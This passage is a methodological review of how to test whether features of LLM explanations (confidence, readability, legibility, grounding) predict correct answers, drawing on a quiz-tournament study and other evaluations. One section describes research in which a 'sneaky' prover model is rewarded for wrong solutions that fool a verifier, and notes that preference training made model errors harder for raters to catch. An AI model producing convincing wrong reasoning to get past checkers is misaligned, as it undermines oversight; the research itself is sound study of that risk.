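Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, consider AUROC less useful than calibration once a system is in use, because adding the same amount to every confidence score leaves AUROC unchanged. Their objection is fair if users take "90%" at face value, but AUROC measures more directly how well a property separates right answers from wrong ones. Most properties also have no calibration to report until a regression turns them into probabilities. Even then, good calibration on the data used for fitting is not very informative. A logistic regression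 on a yes-or-no property always has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero on that data, because it predicts the observed share of correct answers with and without the property.

Calibration also depends on the questions. A constant confidence of 60% would have an ECE of 0.20 on a dataset where 80% of answers were right. In *Decision and System One Models in Rheumatology*, Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues (2026) tested several models in October 2026 on 172 questions from Spanish medical examinations and on written descriptions of patients. One was Jev 1.13, which picks an option and gives a probability for each without writing any text. On the examination questions in English, its average probability for the chosen option and its accuracy were both 92%. On 52 patient cases where the options included the correct diagnosis, its average probability was 66% and its accuracy was 50%.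 Its AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.74.

### Comparing with the base rate

The citation rule's 66% accuracy means little without the base rate, the share of answers that are correct. The base rate is 60%, so predicting that every answer is correct would be 60% accurate, and the citation rule improves on that by six percentage points.

With a higher base rate, the same property can give a higher accuracy but do worse than calling every answer right. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 answers are right, and explanations cite a clue for 560 of them and for 80 of the 200 wrong ones. The citation rates are still 70% and 40%, but the rule is now correct 68% of the time, 12 points less than calling every answer right. A logistic regression with a 50% cut-off would avoid this mistake only by ignoring the citations. It would call every answer right, because even those without a citation are right 67% of the time,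 and would score 80%, the same as with a property that had no predictive value.

Citations remain informative in this second dataset, since 33% of answers without a citation are wrong, compared with 12.5% of those with one. Accuracy at a 50% cut-off doesn't reflect this difference. A study should therefore report the base rate next to any accuracy figure, and preferably the AUROC too.

### Many properties, one dataset

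Researchers rarely test only one property. Gor and colleagues ran 57 single-property regressions on their quiz data, with a significance threshold of p < 0.05. If none of the 57 properties had predictive value, about three would still pass on average (57 × 0.05 = 2.85). If the tests were also independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 95%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each property would need a p-value below 0.05 ÷ 57, or about 0.0009. Holm's method is a little less strict and gives the same protection. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 ÷ 57, the next with 0.05 ÷ 56 and so on, and stops at the first failure. The Benjamini-Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false positives among the properties that pass, which suits a search for candidates to study further. The library *evalci* (2026) applies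 either Holm's method or Benjamini-Hochberg to every comparison in a study, including those a researcher might otherwise leave out of the report.

The result for invented citations would remain significant after any of these corrections. If the answers are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio is 2.7 to 4.6, and the p-value is far below 0.0009.

The property with the highest AUROC has usually benefited from chance, so its AUROC tends to be too high, and correcting for multiple tests doesn't fix this. With only 100 answers, 60 of them right, the best of 57 useless and independent properties would typically reach an AUROC of about 0.64. That is almost as high as the 0.65 for citations, whose relationship with correctness is real by construction. Choosing the cut-off that works best on the same data also tends to exaggerate how well a property predicts correct answers.

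The remedy is to choose the property, fit the regression and set the cut-off on one group of questions, then measure performance on another. All answers to the same question must go in the same group. If ten models answer a question and seven of their answers go into the first group, the regression can fit quirks of that question, and the other three answers are no longer a fair test. When data are scarce, the researcher can divide the questions into five parts and test on each part in turn, using the other four for the earlier steps.

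New questions of the same type are still a fairly easy test. Madrid-García and colleagues looked at what would happen if doctors accepted answers with a probability of at least 90% and reviewed the rest. Of Jev's accepted answers, 98.5% were correct on the examination questions but 84.6% on the patient cases. Only 13 patient cases reached the threshold, so the second figure is imprecise. The researchers recommend choosing thresholds on separate data for each model and task.

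### Answers that are not independent

The standard formulas treat each answer as a separate piece of evidence. But if the 1,000 answers come from ten models that each answered the same 100 questions, a hard question produces many wrong answers at once. The design effect shows how much this matters for an estimate such as overall accuracy:

design effect = 1 + (answers per question − 1) × ρ,

where ρ is the correlation between answers to the same question. If ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 3.7, and the 1,000 answers provide about as much information on accuracy as 270 independent ones.

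How much the odds ratio's interval widens also depends on how the citations are spread across questions. If the models all cite a clue on some questions and none of them do on others, the interval widens by the full amount, from 2.7–4.6 to about 2.1–5.8. If citing varies freely among the answers to each question, it widens much less.

Clustered standard errors estimate this from the data by measuring how much answers in the same group tend to be right or wrong together. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) calculated them for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. On DROP, which asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages of text, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 10% larger. Asking a model the same question several times also creates groups, and Miller advises averaging the scores for those answers before calculating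 the standard error.

Answers from the same model also form a group, which can do more than widen an interval. The 1,000 answers in the example could have come from two agents:

| | Answers | Cites a clue | Right with a citation | Right without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 500 | 94% | 80% | 80% |
| Agent B | 500 | 22% | 40% | 40% |

These figures add up to the original table, with its odds ratio of 3.5, but citing a clue doesn't predict a correct answer within either agent. Agent A is more accurate and cites clues more often. The citation is therefore a useful hint only to someone who doesn't know which agent wrote the explanation, and a third agent might have the opposite habits. Differences in question difficulty can create a similar misleading association.

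A mixed-effects model deals with this by giving each question and each agent its own baseline:

log-odds of a right answer = *a* + *b* × citation + question baseline + agent baseline.

The coefficient *b* then mostly reflects whether an agent does better than usual when it cites a clue, after allowing for the question's difficulty. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) used baselines like these for test items and participants, treating each language model as one participant. Removing either set made the statistical model fit significantly worse. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, point out that mixed-effects models also estimate each item's difficulty, which a simple average cannot do.

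Neither method works well with few groups. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives about 50 groups as the usual minimum for clustered errors. It puts the false-positive rate at 8–12%, instead of the intended 5%, when there are 11 to 20 models. Gor and colleagues' quiz data come from 16 agents, so the data can support firmer conclusions about those agents than about AI systems in general.

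The bootstrap is a convenient way to get an interval for AUROC. The researcher randomly draws as many questions as the dataset contains, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the AUROC. After a thousand or more rounds, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Whenever a question is drawn, all its answers should be included. Madrid-García and colleagues did this, keeping the Spanish and English versions of each question together. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026), a study of automated marking, resampled by student.

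### Too few errors

AUROC compares right answers with wrong ones, so its precision depends mainly on the size of the smaller group. The intervals below assume independent answers and the same citation rates as before, 70% for right answers and 40% for wrong ones.

| Right answers | Wrong answers | Approximate 95% interval for AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 400 | 0.62–0.68 |
| 60 | 40 | 0.55–0.75 |
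| 990 | 10 | 0.50–0.80 |

A dataset of 1,000 answers with 10 errors is less informative here than one of 100 answers with 40 errors. The formula behind these intervals is also doubtful in the last row, which has a group of only ten answers. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against such formulas for fewer than a few hundred data points.

Having too few wrong answers to analyze is a growing problem as models improve. In the rheumatology study, GPT-6 Sol answered 171 of the 172 examination questions correctly in each language. Madrid-García and colleagues had asked it for a probability for each option, but they did not report an AUROC because they required at least five right and five wrong answers. GPT-6 Luna made four errors, which was also too few.

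Without that rule, GPT-6 Sol would have had an AUROC above 0.99. It gave a probability of at least 90% to 170 of its right answers and less than 90% to its only wrong one. But the result would have depended entirely on that one wrong answer, and the answer key may be wrong about it. The question asked for the most effective way to prevent hip fractures. The official answer, from an exam more than a decade old, was physical activity, while GPT-6 Sol and several other models chose bisphosphonates, a class of bone-strengthening drugs. The researchers note that the key may no longer reflect current practice.

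The patient cases were harder. GPT-6 Sol got 12 of the 52 wrong, which was enough to estimate an AUROC of 0.87 with an interval from 0.75 to 0.96. The estimate is also imprecise when a model gets too few answers right. A small model called Laya got only 5 of the 52 right, and its AUROC of 0.32 had an interval from 0.03 to 0.73, so its ranking could be anything from almost perfectly reversed to fairly good.

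Estimating the AUROC of the citation property to within 0.05 would take at least 90 errors, however many right answers there were. At its error rate on the examination, GPT-6 Sol would have to answer more than 15,000 questions to make that many errors. Fewer questions would be enough if they were harder, but a property that predicts correct answers on hard questions may not predict them as well on easy ones.

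## A quiz tournament that tested 57 properties

In the two quiz tournaments that produced the boron question, AI agents got about 40% of the bonus questions wrong, which gave Gor and colleagues plenty of wrong answers to compare with right ones. They scored the agents' explanations on 57 properties and tested whether each property predicted a right answer and whether it predicted which explanation people followed. They released the study in May 2026 and published it at a conference in July, and some figures differ between the two versions.

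### How the tournaments worked

The 23 human players formed nine teams. All the players had competed in academic quizzes before, for an average of just over three years. Each team drafted two AI agents as teammates, and the lowest-scoring team usually chose first. The players knew the agents only by nicknames such as Magicarp and RodeRunner, so they had to learn during play which ones were good.

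The games alternated between two kinds of question. On a "tossup", any player or agent could interrupt the moderator with an answer. One tossup began by describing a large-headed man in a multi-colored top hat, and an agent interrupted with "Willy Wonka" at 90% confidence, but the correct answer was Christ. The team immediately asked to mute the agent, which stopped it from answering any more tossups in that game. Gor and colleagues estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting agents than they would have by leaving them on.

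A team that answered a tossup correctly earned a bonus question in three parts. The data on explanations come from these. Each part had the same order of play:

1. The human players conferred and agreed on a guess without any help from the agents.
2. They saw an answer from each of their two agents, with a confidence figure and a short explanation.
3. They gave a final answer, which was the only one that scored.

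Because the players committed to a guess first, the researchers could see how the agents changed the players' minds. The 24 games produced 1,440 of these decisions on 420 different question parts.

Outside participants built the agents in an open competition. Some agents used a single model with a carefully written prompt, and others passed the question through up to four models. The study reports 16 agents, built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but its specifications list only eight for bonus questions. Those eight used GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 and several smaller models. In one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku proposed the answer and Cohere's Command-R wrote the explanation.

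QANTA, the project that ran the competition, had told builders it would score bonus agents by how much their answers and explanations helped a computer "captain" decide which agent to trust. So the builders had an unusual incentive to make the explanations useful, or at least convincing.

### The seven families of properties

A program computed 49 of the properties, and GPT-4o rated the other eight on a scale from 1 to 5.

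| Family | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o ratings | 8 | understanding of the question, evidence grounding, coherence |
| Expressions of certainty | 6 | hedges, modal verbs, match between wording and stated confidence |
| Relation to the question | 8 | shared words, semantic similarity, named entities |
| Surface language | 15 | word count, sentence length, readability |
| Structure | 9 | quotation marks, references to a clue, words such as "because" |
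| Type of reasoning | 5 | elimination, analogy, definition |
| Address to the reader | 6 | "I think", "consider", admissions of not knowing |

Many of the computed properties are crude. For example, the program counted an explanation as reasoning by analogy if it contained a term such as "similar to", "resembles" or "like", so "elements like boron" would presumably have counted.

For each property, Gor and colleagues fitted a logistic regression on 3,720 answers to predict whether the agent's answer was right, as judged by an answer-equivalence tool called PEDANTS. They fitted a second regression, on only 90 cases, to predict whether people chose the explanation. They scored each property by accuracy, the share of cases that the regression classified correctly.

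### What predicted a right answer

GPT-4o's rating of how well the explanation showed an understanding of the question came first, at 76%. Gor and colleagues don't report the base rate needed for comparison, which is the share of right answers among the 3,720. An agent picked at random was right in 59.4% of the teams' decisions (59.2% in the July version), but this only approximates the base rate, because 1,440 decisions with two agents each would give only 2,880 answers.

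| Property | Scored by | Accuracy | Points above 59% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question understanding | GPT-4o | 76% | 17 |
| Evidence grounding | GPT-4o | 74% | 15 |
| Displayed expertise | GPT-4o | 74% | 15 |
| Confidence alignment | Program | 74% | 15 |
| Reasoning coherence | GPT-4o | 72% | 13 |
| Reasoning transparency | GPT-4o | 71% | 12 |
| Modal verb count | Program | 65% | 6 |
| Flesch reading ease | Program | 59% | 0 |

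The top six properties are well ahead of the rest. Reading ease ranked 14th of 57, but if 59% of the answers were correct, calling every answer correct would have done at least as well. The 42 properties below the top 15 had accuracies of 59% or less. They may still carry some information that accuracy doesn't reflect, but none of them would help much in judging a single answer.

"Confidence alignment" is the only computed property near the top. It measures how well the certainty of an explanation's wording matches the agent's confidence figure. It may rank high because most explanations use fairly confident wording. The match would then be good when the figure was high and poor when it was low, so the property would mostly repeat the agent's stated confidence. Stated confidence was not among the 57 properties, so the study has no direct comparison of the two.

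### What GPT-4o may have been rating

The other five leading properties are all GPT-4o ratings, which is a problem if GPT-4o could work out the answers itself. Neither version of the paper prints the prompt it was given. But one of GPT-4o's eight tasks was to rate whether an explanation cited specific clues, which requires seeing the question, and another was to rate whether the explanation supported the stated answer, which requires seeing that answer. GPT-4o therefore probably had enough information to judge for itself whether the answer was right.

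This matters most for the property that came first. The agent that answered carbon understood the boron question and only got the arithmetic wrong. A careful rater would therefore give it a high mark for understanding, but a rater that noticed the wrong answer might give it a lower one.

The three GPT-4o ratings that did badly were reasoning depth, overconfidence and whether the explanation supports the stated answer. None made the July version's top 15, so none exceeded 59%. The last is a narrow kind of coherence that a grader can judge without any factual knowledge. "Reasoning coherence", which reached 72%, was defined as a logical flow from the clues to the answer, and a grader that can work out the right answer from the clues will often find that a wrong one doesn't follow from them. Leaked knowledge would produce this pattern. But nearly every explanation may have supported its own answer,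 in which case that rating would have varied too little to predict anything.

GPT-4o could not have recognised every wrong answer. It was also the model behind two of the eight bonus agents, and a grader is likely to share the mistakes of an agent built on the same model. So the leak could explain part of the result without explaining all of it. Having GPT-4o judge the answers without the explanations would show how much the leak explains, but the paper doesn't report such a test.

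### Agents, questions and 57 tests

The agents' accuracies on the tournament questions ranged from 30% to 80%. As with the two invented agents earlier, a property could predict correctness only because strong agents' explanations have it more often. Suppose half the answers came from agents that were right 78% of the time and half from agents that were right 40% of the time. The base rate would be 59%. Someone who called every answer from the first group right and every answer from the second group wrong, without reading any explanations, would be correct 69% of the time, only three points below the result for coherence.

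Gor and colleagues do not mention clustering, baselines for agents or questions, or a correction for running 57 tests, and they don't say whether they measured accuracy on held-out data. Some of these omissions are more serious than others.

Testing on held-out data would probably change the results little for the leading predictors of correctness, because a regression with one property can barely overfit 3,720 answers. These predictors would also remain significant after correcting for 57 tests. The gap between 76% and 59% would still be clear after accounting for clustering by question. There were about nine answers per question part, and if their correlation was 0.3, the 3,720 answers would be equivalent to about 1,100 independent ones, giving a margin of error of about 2.5 points around 76%.

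The missing baselines for agents are the bigger problem. With eight or even 16 agents, a few that were both accurate and good at citing clues could account for much of the result. The finding that highly rated explanations accompanied right answers in these tournaments is solid, but it is unclear whether the ratings would help someone who already knew which agent wrote the explanation.

### Which explanations people followed

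Mostly different properties predicted people's choices. The presence of quotation marks was the best predictor, with 70% accuracy, tied with phrases such as "I think" and "I believe", which the main text leaves out. Semantic similarity to the question followed at 66%, and the number of words shared with the question at 63%. Neither quotation marks nor semantic similarity is among the top 15 predictors of correctness, so their accuracy there was 59% or less.

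Gor and colleagues conclude that people rely on surface features while the quality of the reasoning predicts a right answer, but the contrast is probably less sharp than that. Quotation marks, shared words and references to a clue are all rough signs that an explanation is about the question, so the players may have been using them to judge whether the explanation was grounded in it. One team had to choose between an answer with 95% confidence and another with 80%. A player said of the less confident agent, "I trust [System 1's] citation more", because it came from the text of the question. The team switched to that agent's answer, which was right.

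According to the study, evidence grounding is also the only property that ranked high for both correctness and human choice. It came second for correctness and ninth for human choice, although one caption places it in the top six for both. The evidence that people responded to what GPT-4o rated as grounding is thin. Grounding predicted human choice with 58% accuracy, which is about 52 of the 90 explanations. If half of the explanations were chosen, guessing would get 45 right on average and at least 52 right about one time in 12. So if all 57 properties were unrelated to human choice, around five would still be expected to do as well as grounding did.

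On the same assumption, the result for quotation marks would remain significant after correction for 57 tests, but the result for semantic similarity would not. That calculation treats the 90 cases as independent, which is generous when they come from nine teams. The paper is also unclear about which relationships are negative, because hollow markers in its main chart are defined as negative relationships in the caption but as non-significant results in the text.

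### When teams trusted the wrong answer

The teams' first guesses were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7% of the time. Always picking the better of the two agents' answers would have scored 77.6%.

Gor and colleagues measured two kinds of mistake. Under-reliance means keeping a wrong guess when an agent has offered the right answer, and it happened in 3.9% of such cases. Over-reliance means giving up a right guess for an agent's wrong answer, and it happened in 1.7%. These figures are from the May version of the paper; the July version gives 3.7% and 1.5%. The May percentages are based on 998 and 666 cases. The two groups shouldn't overlap, because a team's first guess can't be both wrong and right, but they add up to 1,664, which is more than the 1,440 decisions. Gor and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy.

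The rate of under-reliance was low partly because players were usually unsure of their own guess. They were unsure in 820 of the 998 cases, and almost always took the agent's answer. When they were confident but wrong, they kept the wrong guess 16.9% of the time. Teams did worst when one agent agreed with their wrong guess and the other had the right answer, keeping the wrong guess in 20 of 31 cases.

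Teams also abandoned a right guess in 8 of the 62 cases where neither agent had agreed with it. QANTA's *2025 Competition Results* describes a bonus question whose answer was Luxembourg City. The agents suggested Bonn and Brussels, and teams that had been discussing Luxembourg moved towards those answers.

To find out why teams changed their answers, one of the study's authors watched the recordings and noted what the players mentioned. The appendix to the May version covers 682 decisions in which the right answer was available, either from the agents or in the team's first guess. In 375 of them, the agents agreed and the team took their shared answer, which was right every time. That perfect record owes something to the selection, since cases where the team and both agents were all wrong had already been removed. The percentages for the other 307 decisions correspond to these counts:

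| Basis for the choice | Decisions | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|
| The players' own knowledge | 231 | 91% |
| An agent's explanation | 30 | 83% |
| Apparently random | 22 | 50% |
| An agent's reputation | 13 | 69% |
| Stated confidence | 11 | 55% |

The study's claim that confidence is near chance when people and agents disagree appears to rest on the last row, which amounts to 6 right answers out of 11. The 95% interval for that rate is about 23% to 83%, and the difference from the 30 choices based on explanations could also be due to chance. The main text gives the rate as 52.3% and the appendix as 54.5%, but only the appendix figure matches a whole number of right answers out of 11. More importantly, the row only shows how often players were right when they said they were going by confidence. To decide whether to ignore the agents' confidence, someone would need to know whether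 it was higher on answers the agents got right, and the row doesn't show that. The boron question is a single example that fits the claim.

Teams switched away from wrong guesses 12% more often when explanations referred to specific evidence in the question. Teams also improved with practice. When the agents disagreed, teams picked the right answer 27.1% of the time at first and 75.0% by the end, or 87.5% in the July version. Some of this improvement may come from learning which agents were good and some from reading explanations better, but the study can't separate the two.

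### How far the results apply

Gor and colleagues acknowledge that their data are observational. Nobody varied the explanations or the confidence figures while holding the answers fixed, so the 12% figure doesn't show that adding citations would make people switch more often. They recommend randomised experiments to test this. They also warn against generalising from a quiz to medicine or law, where people decide under different pressures. The players were enthusiasts who knew the format well, and one of the study's authors was on a team.

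The question writers also targeted known weaknesses of AI systems, such as wordplay, cultural references and reasoning about time, and some planted clues that pointed to the wrong answer. One question about a rapper hinted at several other rappers, and QANTA reports that agents gave confident wrong answers to it. A misled agent can cite a real clue and still be wrong, so grounding might predict correctness better on ordinary questions. Harder questions also lower the base rate of correct answers, which leaves more room for any property to improve on it.

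The models behind the agents date from 2024 and early 2025, and their explanations were brief justifications, not long reasoning traces. Stronger models would get more of these questions right, and their remaining mistakes might differ on all 57 properties. TRAILS's *QANTA 2026* announced a follow-up competition for June 2026 with photographs, diagrams and maps among the clues, so explanations could also go wrong by misdescribing a picture.

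## Comprehensibility

People use "comprehension" for three qualities: how easy the text is to read, how well a reader can follow and check the reasoning, and whether the model understood the question. A response can have the first two without the third. For example, a model asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine might write, "Boron is element 5. The next element is number 6, which is carbon." The text is easy to read, and anyone with a periodic table can check it in seconds, but the model has answered a different question.

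Formulas based on word and sentence length measure reading ease. Researchers often use "legibility" to mean how well others can follow and check the reasoning. They measure it by asking readers to rate the reasoning, giving people a few seconds to judge whether it is right, or testing what a weaker model can do with it. A model grader usually rates question understanding by comparing the explanation with the question.

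### Reading ease

The Flesch formula uses only words per sentence and syllables per word, so reordering the words in a sentence doesn't change its score, even if the result is nonsense. For example, the formula gives a score of about 55 to both "Boron is element 5 and fluorine is element 9, so the midpoint is 7, which is nitrogen" and "Nitrogen is element 5 and boron is element 9, so the fluorine is 7, which is midpoint."

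The reading-ease formula also does not account for who is reading. In *ELI-WHY*, Joshi, He and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 to answer "why" questions for readers with an elementary, high-school or graduate education. Human raters thought the explanations suited the intended level about half the time, compared with 79% for explanations the researchers collected from the web. The graduate versions were longer and used rarer words, but the reading-ease scores for the three levels overlapped heavily. Three other models produced similar results. If a model writes at much the same level for every reader, its reading-ease scores cannot vary much with correctness.

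### Dense prose in Colombian law

The most detailed evidence on readability and correctness comes from *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, October 2026), which tested 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, on 1,042 legal questions in Spanish. Of these, 737 called for a written answer, giving 11,055 written answers. Two model graders compared each answer with an expert's and scored its correctness from 0 to 1. Three quarters of the score depended on matching factual claims and one quarter on similarity of meaning. The average score was 0.37, and no model averaged more than 0.451.

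The study treats correctness as a matter of degree and applies it to the whole text. It tests whether readable text is more accurate, but not whether an explanation predicts the correctness of a separate final answer.

The apparent link between denser prose and correctness may be due to length, since longer answers also scored higher and the Spanish readability formulas in the study depend heavily on sentence length.

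| Property | Compared across | Correlation with correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 15 models | 0.78 |
| Answer length | 11,055 answers | 0.21 |
| Reading ease, controlling for length | 15 models | −0.31 (p = 0.27) |

The last row is a partial correlation, which measures the relationship between two variables after allowing for a third. Suppose that reading ease and length had a correlation of −0.6, so that models with longer answers wrote harder prose. Because length has a correlation of 0.78 with correctness, reading ease would then have a correlation of about −0.6 × 0.78 = −0.47 with correctness, even if the two were related only through length.

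Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that controlling for length removes the apparent link is slightly too strong. The remaining correlation of −0.31 is still in the direction of denser prose being more correct. With only 15 models, its 95% interval runs from roughly −0.7 to 0.3, so the data are consistent with anything from no relationship to a fairly strong one.

The two figures for length differ so much because the first compares averages. Stronger models wrote more, and the scoring method gave credit for the extra correct claims. The second row is the relevant one for someone reading a single answer, and there length accounts for only about 4% of the variation in rank. Part of that 4% comes from the type of question. Answers to open-ended cases averaged 308 words and scored 0.475, while answers to narrower questions averaged 91 words and scored 0.364.

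The experts' answers are a good reason not to treat reading ease as a sign of correctness. All of them count as correct, but on the narrower questions their average reading ease fell from 52.5 for the simplest questions to 37.7 for the most complex. The average for the models' answers fell from 42.8 to 37.4. An answer's reading ease may therefore reflect how difficult the legal question is. Reading ease was probably no help in the quiz tournament either.

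### Reasoning that others can follow

Reasoning traces that are good for training a model can be hard for people to follow. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) trained four small models to answer questions about events that overlap in time, using several kinds of reasoning trace paired with correct answers. Raw traces from DeepSeek-R1 gave the highest accuracy for three of the four models. But when people rated whether they could follow each step without confusion, these traces averaged 3.46 out of 5, while traces that an algorithm had built from the relevant facts averaged 4.84. The ratings can't show whether traces that are easier to follow lead to correct answers more often, because every trace people saw came with a correct answer.

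Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, tested how well reasoning traces help weaker models. They collected 84,396 traces from 12 open models and kept the problems that all 12 had solved. They then cut each trace off at successive points and measured how often Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B reached the right answer from the partial trace. More accurate models tended to write less helpful traces (the correlation was −0.39, or −0.37 after controlling for length), possibly because they skip steps that a weaker model needs.

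The pattern has large exceptions. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate model but ranked 11th for helpfulness, while Kimi-K2-Thinking was among the four most accurate and ranked first. The overall ranks that Roytburg and colleagues publish for the 12 models give a correlation of only about −0.17.

*Evaluating Chain-of-Thought Reasoning through Reusability and Verifiability* (Aggarwal, Mishra and Awekar, 2026) defines reasoning as verifiable if other models that follow it reach the same answer as the model that wrote it. Four models wrote reasoning for five benchmarks, and ten smaller models then followed it. The four models' rankings by verifiability and by accuracy had an average Kendall's tau of 0.20, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that verifiability and accuracy don't correlate, but four models give only six pairs to compare, so the study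 could easily have missed a real relationship.

A clear but mistaken explanation can also score well on verifiability in this sense. The invented explanation that mistakes fluorine for element 7 would score very well, because almost any reader who followed it would arrive at carbon. In a later version of the study, Aggarwal and colleagues asked the writers to corrupt their reasoning so that it led to a wrong answer. On school maths problems, the models that read the corrupted reasoning abandoned 49% of the answers they had got right on their own.

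Making an explanation smoother may hide its errors. Zhu and colleagues tested how well AI models could rate answers from seven other models when shown the explanations. The raters tended to do worst on answers from the most accurate models, mainly because they missed those models' mistakes. The researchers also followed one small model, Tulu 3.1 8B, through its training, using wrong answers to school maths problems that raters had accepted when they saw no explanation. With explanations, raters caught 72% of these errors before the model's preference training, which teaches it to write responses that people prefer, and 60% afterwards. Rewriting explanations in a different style didn't help raters, but adding information did, such as a comparison with the model's other attempts at the same problem.

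Most of these results compare one model with another. None of these studies directly tests whether a single model's more legible explanations are right more often, which is what a reader who always uses the same model needs to know. The relationship could be reversed within a model, if the model writes more clearly about problems it can solve than about those it can't.

Legible text also gives readers little indication of which steps mattered. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) restarted a model 50 times from each point in its reasoning and measured the share of runs that reached the same final answer. They called a step important if it changed that share substantially. In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote, in almost the same words, that it might have made an error. One of these steps didn't change the share, while the other raised it from about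 52% to 94%.

Du and colleagues then asked other models to find the important steps by reading. Even the best models scored far below what was achievable given the noise in the measurements. On reasoning that ended in a wrong answer, models trained for the task scored up to about 0.3, when roughly 0.6 was achievable. On reasoning that ended in a right answer, they scored no more than 0.10, when at least 0.5 was achievable. A reader can therefore follow every line of a correct solution without knowing which line the answer depended on.

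### Training models to write checkable solutions

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) first trained a model on school maths problems with rewards for correct answers alone. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate, especially on problems that the model could not solve reliably. This is weak evidence that, within a single model, reasoning that is hard to check is more likely to be wrong, though the reason may simply be that harder problems are harder to check.

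The researchers then set up a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. Each round had two stages:

1. The verifier learned to predict whether a solution was correct, using examples from earlier rounds.
2. The prover practised two roles. In the "helpful" role it earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect solutions that convinced it.

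Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool. People also became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions, although the prover's training used no human judgements. People became less accurate at judging the sneaky solutions, but that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

Kirchner and colleagues define legibility by whether a checker accepts right solutions and rejects wrong ones. A wrong solution can therefore be legible if its error is easy to find. This kind of legibility helps readers who check the solution, but very little if they only notice that it looks easy to check. Training also rewards the sneaky prover for producing wrong solutions that look sound.

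The helpful prover was also less accurate than the model trained for correctness alone, a drop that Kirchner and colleagues call the legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) put the accuracies at 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the model trained for correctness alone. They tried to avoid the tax by having one model solve the problem and a second, the translator, rewrite the solution in a form that is easier to check. In their test with small models, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions 56.9%, while their version of the older method reached 22.3%. The 22.3% may be unfairly low, because the model in that version had no chance to reason before writing its solution.

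The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so about 43% of its tidier solutions were wrong. Its training discouraged it from making wrong answers convincing, but Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the errors easier to spot. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) similarly reports that extra rewards for reasoning quality raised quality scores but left accuracy about the same. If developers can make explanations clearer without making answers more accurate, a reader can't infer that the model with the clearer explanations is more accurate.

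### Whether the model understood the question

GPT-4o's ratings of question understanding predicted correctness with 76% accuracy in the quiz tournament, the highest of the 57 properties. These ratings may be a stronger signal than reading ease partly because they compare the explanation with the question, while a readability formula uses only the explanation. An agent that misreads the question and looks for the element after boron will be right only by luck, however clearly it writes. Misunderstanding is more informative than understanding, though, because an agent can understand a question and still answer incorrectly, as the agent that answered carbon in the tournament did.

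GPT-4o's own knowledge of the answers may have inflated the 76%, and the Colombian benchmark gives another reason for caution. It separately scored how directly each answer addressed the question, regardless of correctness. The models averaged between 0.73 and 0.82 out of 1, but the correlation between this score and correctness was only 0.08 across the 11,055 answers.

Addressing a question is only part of understanding it, so the two results don't contradict each other. Question understanding is also probably a better predictor for questions that rely on wordplay and misleading clues than for ones that mainly test recall. Many of the tournament questions were of the first kind, and a model can easily misread them. The hardest question in the Colombian benchmark was which judge had written a 2025 ruling, and a model can understand that question but still give the wrong name.

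## Grounding in evidence

GPT-4o's rating of evidence grounding was the second-best predictor of a right answer in the quiz tournament, but a single rating hides large differences in how explanations use evidence. An explanation may point to a specific clue or only repeat words from the question. It may also cite a real source that doesn't support the claim, though most readers take a citation to mean that it does. The measures of grounding that are easiest to compute can give a perfect score to an unsupported claim.

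### From repeated words to real support

Word overlap is useful for measuring grounding when it is calculated as the share of a claim's words that also appear in the question or source. Entity match counts only names, dates and numbers, so common words don't inflate it.

| Claim | Word overlap | Entity match | Does the source support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluorine is element 9 | 100% | 100% | Yes |
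| Fluorine is element 8 | 100% | 100% | No, it contradicts it |
| F has atomic number nine | 0% | 0% | Yes |

Both counts rank the second claim above the third, but a good entailment model should classify all three correctly.

For explanations with citations, there are two common measures:

citation precision = citations that support their claim ÷ all citations

citation recall = claims that a citation supports ÷ all claims.

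*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes precision as a measure of sufficiency and recall as a measure of coverage. If an explanation makes five claims, gives one citation each for three of them, and two of those citations support their claims, its precision is 67% and its recall is 40%. Deleting the bad citation would raise precision to 100%, but three of the five claims would still have no support.

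Checking that a source exists is much easier than checking that it supports the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) examined research reports by 14 models and found that their links usually worked and led to relevant pages, but every provider scored lowest on whether the page supported the claim. That score also fell as the models searched more, while the other two stayed about the same. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) quotes benchmark results in which the share of citations that support their claims ranges from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search.

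### An early test

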